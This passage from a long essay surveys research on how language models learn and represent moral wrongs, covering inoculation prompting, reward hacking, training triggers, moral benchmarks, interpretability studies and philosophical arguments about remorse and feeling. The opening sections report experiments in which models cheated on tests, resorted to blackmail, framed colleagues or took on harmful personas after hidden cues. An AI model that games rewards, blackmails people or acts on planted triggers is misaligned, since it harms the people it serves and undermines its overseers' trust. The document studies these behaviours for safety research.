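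This is strong evidence that misbehaviour can spread without any wrong in the training examples, but it doesn't show exactly what the model learned. A reader of the post asked whether the model had learned to give evil answers or merely unpopular ones, since some bad answers are both. He suggested testing it on sensible but unpopular views, such as doubts about the advice to follow your passion when choosing a career. A model that had learned to give unpopular answers would express these doubts, whereas one that had learned to give bad advice might recommend following your passion.

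Another reader suggested comparing people who admit to an unpopular taste with embarrassment and people who announce it with a smirk. The smirk suggests a wish to provoke, and someone who enjoys provoking others may well show them too little regard in other ways. If misbehaviour spread only from the smirking examples, the model would at least be responding to an attitude towards other people. But it could still have learned from text which attitudes go together, and an opinion about buildings wrongs nobody, even when it is announced with a smirk.

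### Giving permission during training

If a request for insecure code limits the spread of bad behaviour, as in the teaching examples, developers might add such requests when they can't remove the bad examples from training. In this method, called *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a model during training that an otherwise unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that the model does not learn to behave badly in other ways. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

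*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested training prompts that request the behaviour rather than only permit it. One model was trained on programming answers that passed the visible test without solving the problem, an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only the visible test, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained on the same answers without that request. In another setting, training prompts that asked for mean or harassing replies made a model less abusive afterwards.

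Inoculation can also reduce errors that wrong nobody, such as relying on a misleading word, which counts against the idea that it works because permission changes the moral meaning of an act. Wichers and colleagues selected restaurant reviews for training so that those mentioning the ambiance always had high ratings and all others had low ones, then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. A model that had learned to rely on the word "ambiance" did badly on the test. Instructing the model during training to rate reviews that mentioned the ambiance higher recovered most of the lost accuracy.

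A simpler explanation covers both cases. In the toy clinic assistant, a correction changed the weights less when the assistant already gave the corrected answer a high probability. Similarly, if an instruction makes a bad answer likely, the model has less to learn from seeing that answer. Wichers and colleagues found support for this in four of the five cases they tested, where the instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to work best as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In a mathematics setting, where the training made a model agree with users too readily, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond", even though both sentences give the same permission.

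The same mechanism may work in reverse for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that the rate of misbehaviour fell further when they put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved training answers. A decent answer is surprising after such an instruction, so the model has more to learn from it.

Inoculation can also leave a trigger behind. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained models then gave misaligned answers after several innocent instructions, including one to be a truth-seeking AI. These instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. In a different experiment, the researchers included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in training to stop a model from taking on the persona of Hitler. This mostly worked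 when they later left the instruction out. But telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, presumably because this instruction shared most of its words with the one used in training. The results varied widely between training runs.

Training a model on its own answers reduces this problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained with an inoculating instruction on false trivia answers it had written itself, it gave no misaligned answers in tests after an instruction with the opposite meaning. After the exact training instruction, it still gave them 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. Results from one training method may therefore not hold for another, which matters because companies usually train a model on its own answers.

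Researchers have also had mixed results with reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a model discovers which answers score well. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found that models that learned to cheat this way then misbehaved broadly, and that an inoculating instruction prevented the spread. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Their models learned to cheat, but the spread of misbehaviour was inconsistent. Inoculation brought no clear benefit, and in two of the test scenarios the highest rates of misbehaviour came after training with inoculating instructions. However, they trained a single small model once with each of six instructions, so the differences may be due to chance. There was also little misbehaviour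 for inoculation to prevent. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the method doesn't work, though it is a good reason not to assume that it always does.

### Permission in documents

Developers can't always control the instructions in later training, so changing a model's view of cheating beforehand would be useful. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether this would stop misbehaviour from spreading. They trained an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that presented reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model then worked on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where it could score well by cheating.

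Before the second stage of training, the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view when an opponent argued against it, and applied it to related questions. It also rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. A developer who only asked the model what it thought would have concluded that it believed the documents.

After the model learned to cheat, its misbehaviour spread anyway. Jose and Stastny calculated a misalignment score by averaging ten measures. Eight were ratings of the model's conversations with an automated auditor, and two were how often it misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Individual training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 with the documents, and between 0.25 and 0.36 without them. An inoculating instruction in the prompt, without any documents, kept scores close to those of models that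 had never learned to cheat.

The documents had already made blackmail more common before the model learned to cheat, which accounts for part of the difference. But the difference remained when the researchers left out the blackmail scenario. They suspect that the documents, despite describing cheating as good, strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad behaviour.

In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny tried to create a link that the model did not already have. They wrote about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers prefer consequentialist answers to ethical questions, which judge acts by their results. This time the documents worked. After the model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often, whereas learning to cheat had no such effect without the documents. Jose and Stastny mention a similar result by Li and colleagues (2026), who used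 documents to connect a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training a model in one then affected the other. Those two preferences have no moral connection, so these experiments show that an arbitrary association can determine what a model takes from later training.

One possible reason the permissive documents failed is that they changed what the model says about cheating but not the associations that determine how it learns. The model would then praise cheating the way a child might say that sharing is fair only because someone told her so. In Grusec and Goodnow's terms, the model would have perceived the message without accepting it.

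Someone who thinks that models respond to moral meaning could point out that the inoculating instruction permitted cheating on the task at hand, whereas the documents only expressed a general opinion. If the clinic's patient says that her employer may know about her appointment, the clinic doesn't wrong her by telling him. An article arguing that employers benefit from such information doesn't change what the clinic owes her. A model that grasped this difference would treat cheating as acceptable after the instruction and as wrong after the documents. People, too, can become worse by talking themselves into defending something shabby.

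This is a reasonable interpretation, but it makes the restaurant reviews harder to explain, because instructions also worked there. If it were right, we would also expect permission to work at least as well when the model had read the documents too, but one of the instructions that called cheating acceptable became unreliable after this training. The experiment used only one model and one set of problems, with four or five runs for each condition, and Jose and Stastny note that companies train models on written principles at a much larger scale. Their results give good reason to distrust a model's favourable statements as evidence of how it will learn, but they don't show that documents can never change an existing link.

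### Training on reasons

Hoffman's comparison suggests giving a model reasons for good behaviour instead of permission for bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples with better reasons reduced blackmail and similar acts much more than examples showing only good conduct. They also found that training on dilemmas resembling the tests carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations unlike them it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Eleanor has similar trouble with new cases when somebody asks her about fish.

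Stories had a similar effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles together with fiction in which AI characters behave well and the narration explains their decisions. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of cases, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers were not sure which features of the stories mattered and thought any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. If so, the model may have learned what sort of character to be, and the reasons may have mainly described that character.

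One result with the older Claude Sonnet 4 supports this interpretation. In a test where an AI system could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. People are owed honest research whatever the assistant is called, but the earlier training seems to have tied good conduct partly to the name Claude. Even after training on the principles, models answered somewhat differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

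Reasons can also help when the training examples are bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, with or without the written reasoning that led to each answer. That reasoning took account of an instruction to answer wrongly. Including it reduced, but did not eliminate, the misbehaviour that cues could later trigger. A model can infer little from a false answer alone about why someone gave it, and the reasoning adds an explanation that need not involve malice.

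None of these studies compares reasons that mention the victim with reasons that mention only a rule, which is the comparison Hoffman's work calls for. Researchers could produce two sets of training examples with identical conduct and equally careful reasoning. In one set, the assistant would refuse to release a patient's record because the handbook forbids it, and in the other because the patient has not agreed. A model trained on the second set might do better where the handbook has no rule, but it might also have learned only to associate patients' names with refusals.

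### Telling meaning from association

These experiments favour the explanation that bad behaviour spreads through associations. Training on unpopular tastes causes it, mentions of fishing trips or a class can bring it out, and inoculation also works against an error about restaurants. Insecure code shares hardly any vocabulary with praise for Nazis, so the model must associate them through something more general than words, such as the kind of character who would do both. People recognise wrongs partly by knowing how bad characters behave, but someone could learn this from films alone and still be unable to say what a particular victim was owed.

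In most of these experiments, the wrong acts were also the kind that disreputable people do, so the experiments couldn't fully separate the two explanations. Researchers would need to test wrongs that look respectable and harmless acts that look shabby. Suppose they trained one copy of the clinic's assistant on courteous, professional letters that tell employers about appointments after the patients have refused permission, and another on crude, gossipy messages containing the same facts, which the patients had asked the clinic to send in that style. If bad behaviour spread mainly from the gossip, the model would be responding to the language's association with disreputable people. If it spread mainly from the courteous letters, the model would be responding to the patients' refusals, since nothing in the letters' tone suggested wrongdoing.

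## Whether models tell wrongs from other faults

A model that links certain acts with disreputable people might still treat all faults, such as the phone call and the misspelt street name, much the same. Psychologists have a simple way to test whether children can tell wrongs from other faults.

### What an authority can permit

Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether misdeeds at school would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. Even preschool children tend to say that talking without raising a hand would then be all right but hitting would still be wrong. They explain that hitting hurts the other child, but when they explain why pupils should raise their hands, they mention only the rule. Turiel brought this work together in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983). It supports what psychologists call the moral/conventional distinction, between acts that people judge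 wrong whatever the rules are and acts that they judge wrong only because a rule forbids them. People also tend to think that moral transgressions are more serious than conventional ones, and that they are wrong in other places too.

Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues objected in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007) that researchers had mostly asked about playground harms. They found that more adults accepted a ship's officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was common, than if it happened recently. More also accepted sergeants physically abusing trainee commandos to prepare them for enemy interrogation if the Pentagon allowed it than if the Pentagon had banned it. So whether people think hurting someone is wrong sometimes depends on custom or authority.

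One could reply that the Pentagon's permission changes more than a rule, because a trainee who joins a course knowing that it includes rough treatment has arguably agreed to it and may have no complaint. The sailor's case is harder to explain this way. At the least, Kelly's examples show that the authority question can indicate moral judgement but does not define it. This is also a reason to be cautious about psychopathic offenders' results on such tests.

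The clinic case also shows that the authority test can't separate wrongs from ordinary mistakes. If the manager had told the assistant that it could discuss appointments with employers, the phone call would still have wronged the woman, just as hitting is still wrong when an authority allows it. But a misspelt street name would also still be a mistake if the manager allowed it. To tell the two apart, one has to ask what would change if the woman herself allowed the act.

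| What the assistant does | If the manager allows it | If the woman allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her employer about the psychiatrist | Still wrongs her | No longer wrongs her |
| Leaves the clinic's standard closing off her letter | No longer a fault | Still breaks the clinic's rule |
| Misspells her street name | Still a mistake | Still a mistake, though she may not mind |

A model that reproduced this pattern for many unfamiliar acts would be telling wrongs from both conventions and mistakes, and keeping track of whose permission counts. The acts would have to be unfamiliar because descriptions of Turiel's schoolchildren are probably in the model's training data.

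Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran part of such a test in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They gave GPT-4 ten scenarios from earlier research on moral and conventional transgressions and asked it to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, but they did not ask whether an authority could have permitted the act. In one scenario, a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. GPT-4 wrote that this violated the passer-by's right to safety and personal autonomy, which identifies both the person wronged and what he was owed. But robbery at gunpoint is a common example of a wrong, and a model could produce that sentence from many similar ones in its training data.

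### Good answers and what they are based on

Aharoni and colleagues paired each of GPT-4's explanations with one by an undergraduate, chosen for its quality, and showed the pairs to nearly 300 US adults without mentioning a computer. The adults rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When later told that a computer had written one explanation in each pair, they identified the computer's explanation more often than chance, possibly because it was better.

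*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two abilities that such a result might show. *Moral performance* is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence* is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's two shopkeepers perform equally well because both give the correct change, but they do so for different reasons.

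A model's good answers may be imitation, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) describes the problem as copying the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. To separate imitation from competence, Haas and colleagues recommend using both adversarial tests, which are designed to make a model fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence.

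The distinction matters in practice. UAB, the university of co-author Joshua May, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. May and his colleagues argue that competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. The clinic, for instance, cannot test its assistant on every call it will take.

### Noticing what matters

A receptionist has to notice which part of a call matters before she can reason about it. An employer may talk about a work schedule, a colleague's holiday and the weather, and nothing marks the mention of a psychiatrist as the one detail in the file that he shouldn't hear. Most test scenarios show which part matters, because they leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie", which already imply that an act is wrong.

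In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave short descriptions of moral situations to six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to people without training in philosophy. Both groups had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Nearly 600 raters then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted the raters' choices into scores using the formula that reward models use.

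On 12 situations from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.33 above them at identifying relevant features, so raters would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. The researchers then prepared 12 situations from unpublished stories, with less morally loaded language and more irrelevant detail. On these, three models were significantly worse than the human answers at identifying relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been slightly ahead, scored 0.35 below them, so raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the human answers, and so did professional philosophers. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons for the features it had identified or at reaching a conclusion.

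This fits the suspicion that models reason well about a wrong once someone has pointed it out. However, the new situations differed from the published ones in several ways, so the models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, the plainer language or not having seen the stories before. The raters also differed, and were mostly from Britain instead of North America. The researchers had selected the best of several human answers for each situation, so a model could score below these answers and still do better than an average person. Developers have since released much stronger models.

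Seth Lazar, who worked on this study, later co-wrote a more optimistic one, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026). It re-examines *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026), a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. When models discuss the dilemmas freely, even strong ones cover only about 60–75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar think this comparison is unfair, because someone writing a checklist tries to include everything, while someone answering a question chooses what to mention, so they asked the models to write checklists too.

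On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the points in the philosophers' lists. But four much smaller models covered between 81.2% and 86.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models can already produce nearly every point a philosopher would list, or a high score is easy to get. A list for almost any dilemma can mention the people affected, the long-term consequences and uncertainty about the facts. Scoring each model's list against the philosophers' points for a *different* dilemma would show how much such general remarks add to the score.

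Zhu and Lazar also compared 11 models with the philosophers on another set of 100 dilemmas. They counted 5,748 points that only the models made and 2,542 that only the philosophers made. Nearly half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. The models had more of these unshared points on duties, rights and autonomy combined (397 to 237), but fewer in the narrower category of general duties and rights (31 to 101). Another language model labeled the points, so small differences may mean little.

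The two researchers attributed much of the remaining gap to how the philosophers had written their lists. Under the benchmark's instructions, each point should be one that most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged 44% of the points too specific. After a rewrite, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original points probably required a particular phrasing or several things at once. But a specific point can also be the one that distinguishes a wrong from other faults. If a philosopher had written "notices that the woman has not agreed to her employer knowing" and someone generalised this to "considers privacy", an assistant could satisfy it by recommending a stronger password.

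Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model may write excellent checklists and still fail in messier settings where it must work out for itself what matters. Models faced that difficulty in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, so the two results are compatible. Models can list most of the considerations that bear on a dilemma when asked, but this shows less about whether they would spot the relevant one during a phone call about schedules.

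### Whether choices follow the reasons

An assistant might notice that the information is the woman's to give out, say so, and then decide on some other basis. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for such mismatches in 13 models. They collected more than 600 answers to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug to save his wife. Another language model sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages contained 86% of the answers, compared with roughly 20% for people, who mostly reason about social rules.

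The models' choices were mostly consistent with their stated reasons, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, Kasat and colleagues found that some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave sophisticated moral reasons for choices that suited a lower stage of moral development. They suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it, and they call this moral ventriloquism.

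Kohlberg's stages don't suit this purpose well, because they classify reasons rather than choices. Heinz might steal the drug because he would be lonely without his wife or because a life matters more than property, so the theft belongs to no stage. It is also unclear why models should go through human stages. Kasat and colleagues treat the models' consistency across six dilemmas as a sign that they aren't responding to the dilemmas, but a person who took dignity seriously would also bring it up in all six. The AI clerks that quoted a charter on fairness and then hired the cheapest crew are a clearer case of stated reasons not influencing a choice, since the charter specified exactly which crew to pick.

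Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, examined only the models' choices, not their explanations. They tested whether these choices were transitive: a model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than desecration, should also judge cruelty worse than desecration. If the preferences are circular instead, no ranking of the acts from bad to worse could have produced them. The researchers showed five models pairs of short descriptions, each violating a different moral principle, and asked which was worse. They calculated the probability of each answer from the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model, or 60 in all.

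In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more probable answer to every pair. Only 8 sets still passed when the researchers required the model to follow its ranking with at least 90% probability. A third test allowed a model to draw on several rankings, as a person with mixed feelings might, and 13 sets passed it. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, Grok moved physical cruelty from the worst violation to the second least bad.

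When Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking, with physical cruelty at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But the pooled rankings for these models didn't match the ranking from any individual set of choices. Researchers who report only averages could therefore credit a model with values that it didn't apply in any single set.

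The test used models with their reasoning switched off, and they might do better if they could think before answering. The order of moral options also affects people's answers. And someone can see that cruelty and betrayal both wrong their victims without being able to say which is worse, so failing to rank wrongs is weak evidence of failing to recognise them. But the models' answers depended on which description came first, and that does count against their competence, because the order has nothing to do with what anyone was owed.

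Libert and colleagues found a similar weakness when models had to act. In one of their three simulated jobs, a support agent decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down for lack of money. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording, and ran nine leading models on them thousands of times. None behaved coherently in all three jobs, and in the most extreme case the wording alone changed the rate of an action by 99 percentage points. Both options were defensible in the situations they chose, so a model that is inconsistent here might still be consistent about a plain wrong. But a person who was torn over the elderly customer would not expect their decision to depend on how the situation was worded.

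### Comparing a theft with a rude remark inside a model

Imitation and competence can produce the same answers, so some researchers examine the calculations behind them. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied 14 models with public weights in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They asked whether models have separate mechanisms for moral judgement or judge a theft in the same way as a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

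The researchers began by writing pairs of short phrases that differ in a word or two. Changing "Comforting a crying child at the playground" to "Mocking a crying child at the playground" makes a moral difference, while changing "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party" to "Avoiding the host" makes a difference in manners. Other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of someone's evidence, and another group describes good and bad things that don't involve anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the purpose of the study said which phrase in each pair was better and what kind of standard the difference involved. The researchers kept the 227 pairs on which the raters largely agreed with the intended answer. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 concerned other norms and 40 were descriptive.

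Each model then completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally". The researchers added up the probabilities of words like "right" and "acceptable" and subtracted those of words like "wrong" and "bad". They also tested the models on the sentences without "morally", because a part of the model that seems to respond to morality might be responding only to that word.

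The next step was to find which parts of the model produced the verdict. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model is choosing the next one. Liga and colleagues gave a model the worse phrase but replaced the output of one head with what that head had produced for the better phrase. If the verdict improved, the head was carrying some of the difference between comforting and mocking. They repeated this for every head and calculated

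$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{h'}|}$$

where $e_h$ is how far the verdict moved when they replaced the output of head $h$, and the sum below the line runs over all the heads in the model. Shares make it possible to compare pairs on which a model has stronger and weaker opinions.

In each model, the researchers had already used a separate set of moral examples to pick out the ten heads that seemed most specialised in moral judgement. They then divided these heads' share on the new moral pairs by their share on the pairs about other norms. Specialised moral heads would give a ratio well above 1. The average over the 14 models was 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it, with 97.5% confidence intervals of 0.92 to 1.07 and 0.84 to 0.96. The heads therefore had about the same share on pairs about faults such as a missed greeting or a forgotten tent as on pairs about wrongs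 such as mocking a child.

These heads do affect the verdict. Disabling them removed about a fifth of the models' preference for the better phrase in moral pairs, and slightly more in pairs about other norms. On 400 sentences other researchers had written for an ethics test, disabling them removed 37–39% of the difference between the models' verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct, while disabling ten random heads removed only 1–3%.

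Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done anything wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the verdict for these pairs as for pairs about conduct. The heads seem to help register that something involving people is good or bad, whether the cause is cruelty or bad luck. An assistant with only this mechanism could not distinguish the wrong done to the woman whose secret it gave away from the loss suffered by the candidate who fairly came second in an examination.

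### What the models know about the difference

The models can also put these distinctions into words. When Liga and colleagues had them complete "is a matter of" after each phrase, with five example sentences to show which words to use, they gave the raters' standard the highest probability 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five standards. So even a model with a billion weights can usually classify mocking a child as a matter of morality and avoiding one's host as a matter of manners.

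For this reason, the shared heads do not show that a model confuses a theft with a rude remark. The model could use the same heads to evaluate both and rely on other information to tell them apart. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate faculty for moral judgement or apply a general ability to evaluate conduct. If the general view is right, people use much the same mental processes to judge thefts and bad manners, but can still tell one from the other.

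It is less clear that the models use the label. In the eight smaller models, Liga and colleagues found a pattern associated with moral words in the numbers that represent a phrase inside the model. Removing this pattern or replacing it with the pattern for another standard weakened the verdict on moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the eight models, and affected the other pairs less or not at all. Knowing that something is a moral matter therefore contributes a little to the verdict. The true contribution could be larger, because the researchers removed the pattern at one layer and the same information may have survived elsewhere in the model.

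One might also expect a small effect when the verdict is only good or bad. A person can see that an act is a bad idea without knowing whether it is wrong or merely foolish. The distinction matters for later questions, such as whose permission would have made the act acceptable, who has a complaint, and whether to apologise or just correct the record. A test of those judgements might find that the label has a much larger effect.

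Some of the study's examples come close to testing whether models recognize who was wronged. The researchers wrote 23 "twins", pairs of phrases that describe the same act but change who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Your child could have a complaint against you, but you could hardly have one against yourself. When the researchers asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models gave moral words a higher probability for the version involving someone else in 84% of the pairs. They condemned that version more strongly in 11 of 28 combinations of model and wording, and less strongly in none. Since the phrases in each pair share nearly all their words, the models cannot be relying only on words associated with crime and cruelty.

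The twins still do not separate wronging people from putting them at risk. Separating the two would require versions that involve the same person and differ only in whether she agreed, as when the clinic confirms a patient's appointment to her employer with or without her consent. Language models, not the five human raters, checked the twins.

Liga and colleagues tested models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading systems. They gave the models raw text to complete, not formatted as a conversation, and measured only the probability of the next word. When they instead asked models to choose between two phrases labelled A and B, only about half of the models did clearly worse with the ten heads disabled than with random heads disabled. The findings may therefore not carry over to a large assistant that reasons at length before it answers.

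*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers larger models, with up to 70 billion weights, and emphasises how well models separate moral concepts. It examines five concerns that some psychologists regard as the foundations of morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the direction for care, for example, Yu and colleagues took the average internal state of a model reading about violations of care and subtracted the average for other violations, including breaches of social convention. They report that these directions match how people label moral concerns in Reddit posts, and that the pattern emerges during the first training on text, before anyone corrects the model's answers. Adding a direction to a model's internal state also shifted its moral answers in predictable ways.

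The two studies are compatible, because a model can keep separate information about cruelty and bad manners while using the same heads to condemn both. In both studies, a direction or feature that distinguishes moral examples may be responding to something that merely accompanies them. Liga and colleagues found that many features that looked moral in their first search mostly detected the word "morally". These features responded almost as strongly to a sentence about a harvest after steady rain if it ended in "morally", and hardly responded to a moral phrase without the word.

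In a further experiment, Liga and colleagues added the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms to the models' internal states. All 14 models became more likely to call a matter moral when asked. But the change lowered their verdicts on every kind of phrase, including descriptions of things, rather than on moral phrases in particular. So a model's ability to apply the label "moral" seems to be partly separate from how it reaches a verdict. An assistant built on such a model might correctly identify the phone call as a moral matter and the street name as a mistake, yet make little use of the difference when judging how bad each was.

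## Whether understanding a wrong requires caring or feeling

An assistant may have enough information to label the phone call a moral matter yet make little use of the label. One might object that it doesn't care about the woman, or that it feels nothing when it learns what it did to her. These objections differ, because caring about her means taking what happens to her into account in what one does, and philosophers disagree about whether that requires feeling. Of the five parts of grasping a wrong, caring is closest to the fourth, treating the wrong as a reason whether or not a penalty follows. But several philosophers think that a system without care or feeling would lack the other parts too, so it could repeat why the call was wrong without understanding it.

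### Gaita on remorse

The philosopher Raimond Gaita puts remorse at the centre of moral life in his book *Good and Evil*. Backström (2026), in *Minstrel Shows and Murderous Tautologies*, quotes his description of it as "a recognition of the reality of another through the shock of wronging her". Gaita compares it with grief, in which people recognise someone's reality through the shock of losing them. A receptionist who had recited the privacy rules for years might meet a patient whose secret he gave away and naturally say that he hadn't understood until then, even though he had learned no new rule. *Evil* (2023), a blog post on Gaita's book, describes this kind of understanding as an orientation that affects everything a person thinks, feels and does, unlike knowing which city is the largest in France.

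Gaita also thinks that remorse is about the victim rather than a norm, and that accounts which make it about the norm become parodies. A receptionist who cried "What have I done? I have breached section four of the handbook!" would sound comical. Michael Thompson's liar, who is ashamed only of his own dishonesty, makes a subtler version of the same mistake.

As an argument about machines, this becomes:

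1. To understand that one has wronged someone is to recognise her reality and the meaning of what one did to her.
2. **Only a being capable of remorse can recognise these things.**
3. Machines are not capable of remorse.
4. So machines cannot understand that they have wronged anyone.

The argument depends mainly on the premise in bold. The first two premises come from Gaita's account, and the third comes from Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*. Sparrow imagines Adam, who must decide whether doctors should keep treating his comatose father. The father's organs could save three other people. Adam installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily. Most people would find this shallow, though nobody thinks it shallow to use an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. If Adam later decides that he chose wrongly, any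 remorse will concern *his* decision. Sparrow thinks that nothing a machine decides is a decision *for it* in this sense, because we cannot make sense of guilt blighting a machine's life or forgiveness transforming it.

Part of Sparrow's reason is that we can tell real remorse from false by people's faces and how they live alongside us. He argues that no amount of output could show whether a machine's words matched its internal state. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because many of Herman's interviewees could not tell whether their abusers' remorse was real, even after years of seeing their faces and living with them. Researchers can also examine the calculations that produce a model's words, so the words are not the only evidence. And even if we cannot tell whether a machine feels remorse, that doesn't show that it feels none.

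The premise in bold is harder to assess. A judge can fully recognise what a stranger did to his victim without feeling remorse, because she did not commit the wrong. Gaita can accept this. *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality* describes him as requiring that genuine remorse for the act be intelligible, not that anyone feel it. But this requirement leads him to a surprising claim about racism. He holds that a white slaveowner who raped an enslaved girl might see the suffering in her eyes and still be unable to see the act as a violation, because remorse towards her was unintelligible to him.

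Backström rejects this. He thinks that racists know they are wronging people and deny it because admitting it would be unbearable. Part of his evidence is the minstrel show, in which white performers caricatured black people. If white audiences had really seen black people that way, he argues, they would not have needed the caricature. On Backström's view, a person who shows no remorse may understand the wrong well enough to have a motive for hiding from it. Missing remorse is therefore poor evidence of missing understanding in people, although this doesn't refute the premise, since someone who suppresses remorse is capable of it. Nobody has shown that a language model has anything comparable to hide from, so its lack of remorse would need some other explanation.

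### Véliz on feeling and valuing

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but experiences nothing. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and insult people as we do, but it would feel no guilt, pity or pain. She thinks that algorithms resemble it in some of their functions, and that neither is a moral agent:

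1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for moral reasons, a being must value something.
3. **Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.**
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove the fourth premise, but she points out that she cannot prove it of rocks either, and she finds too little evidence that algorithms feel. She supports the premise in bold partly by describing how people deliberate. When we consider doing something that might injure someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, and this moves us to stop. Without feeling, she writes, an AI system's "values" would be items on a list with numbers for their importance. In her example, a robot offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. The robot has no idea what aching arms are like, so in her view the person's ache is not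 a reason for it to help, and it is only following an instruction.

She also claims that one has to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, though not every kind of pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This is plausible for wrongs that consist in causing pain. It is less plausible for the receptionist who reads his neighbour's file and tells nobody, or the man who naps in a stranger's bed, since neither causes any pain. To understand these wrongs, one needs to grasp that the file or the bed belonged to somebody else.

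Véliz, like Darwall, uses the example of someone standing on another person's foot. She doubts that a zombie that had never felt pain would be responding to the other person's reason when it stepped off. She may be right that the zombie could not appreciate the pain as a reason, but the authority Darwall gives the foot's owner would hold even if the foot were numb. Véliz could reply that nobody would have such claims if nothing felt good or bad to anyone. Even if that is true, it would show only that *victims* must be able to feel, not that everyone who understands their claims must.

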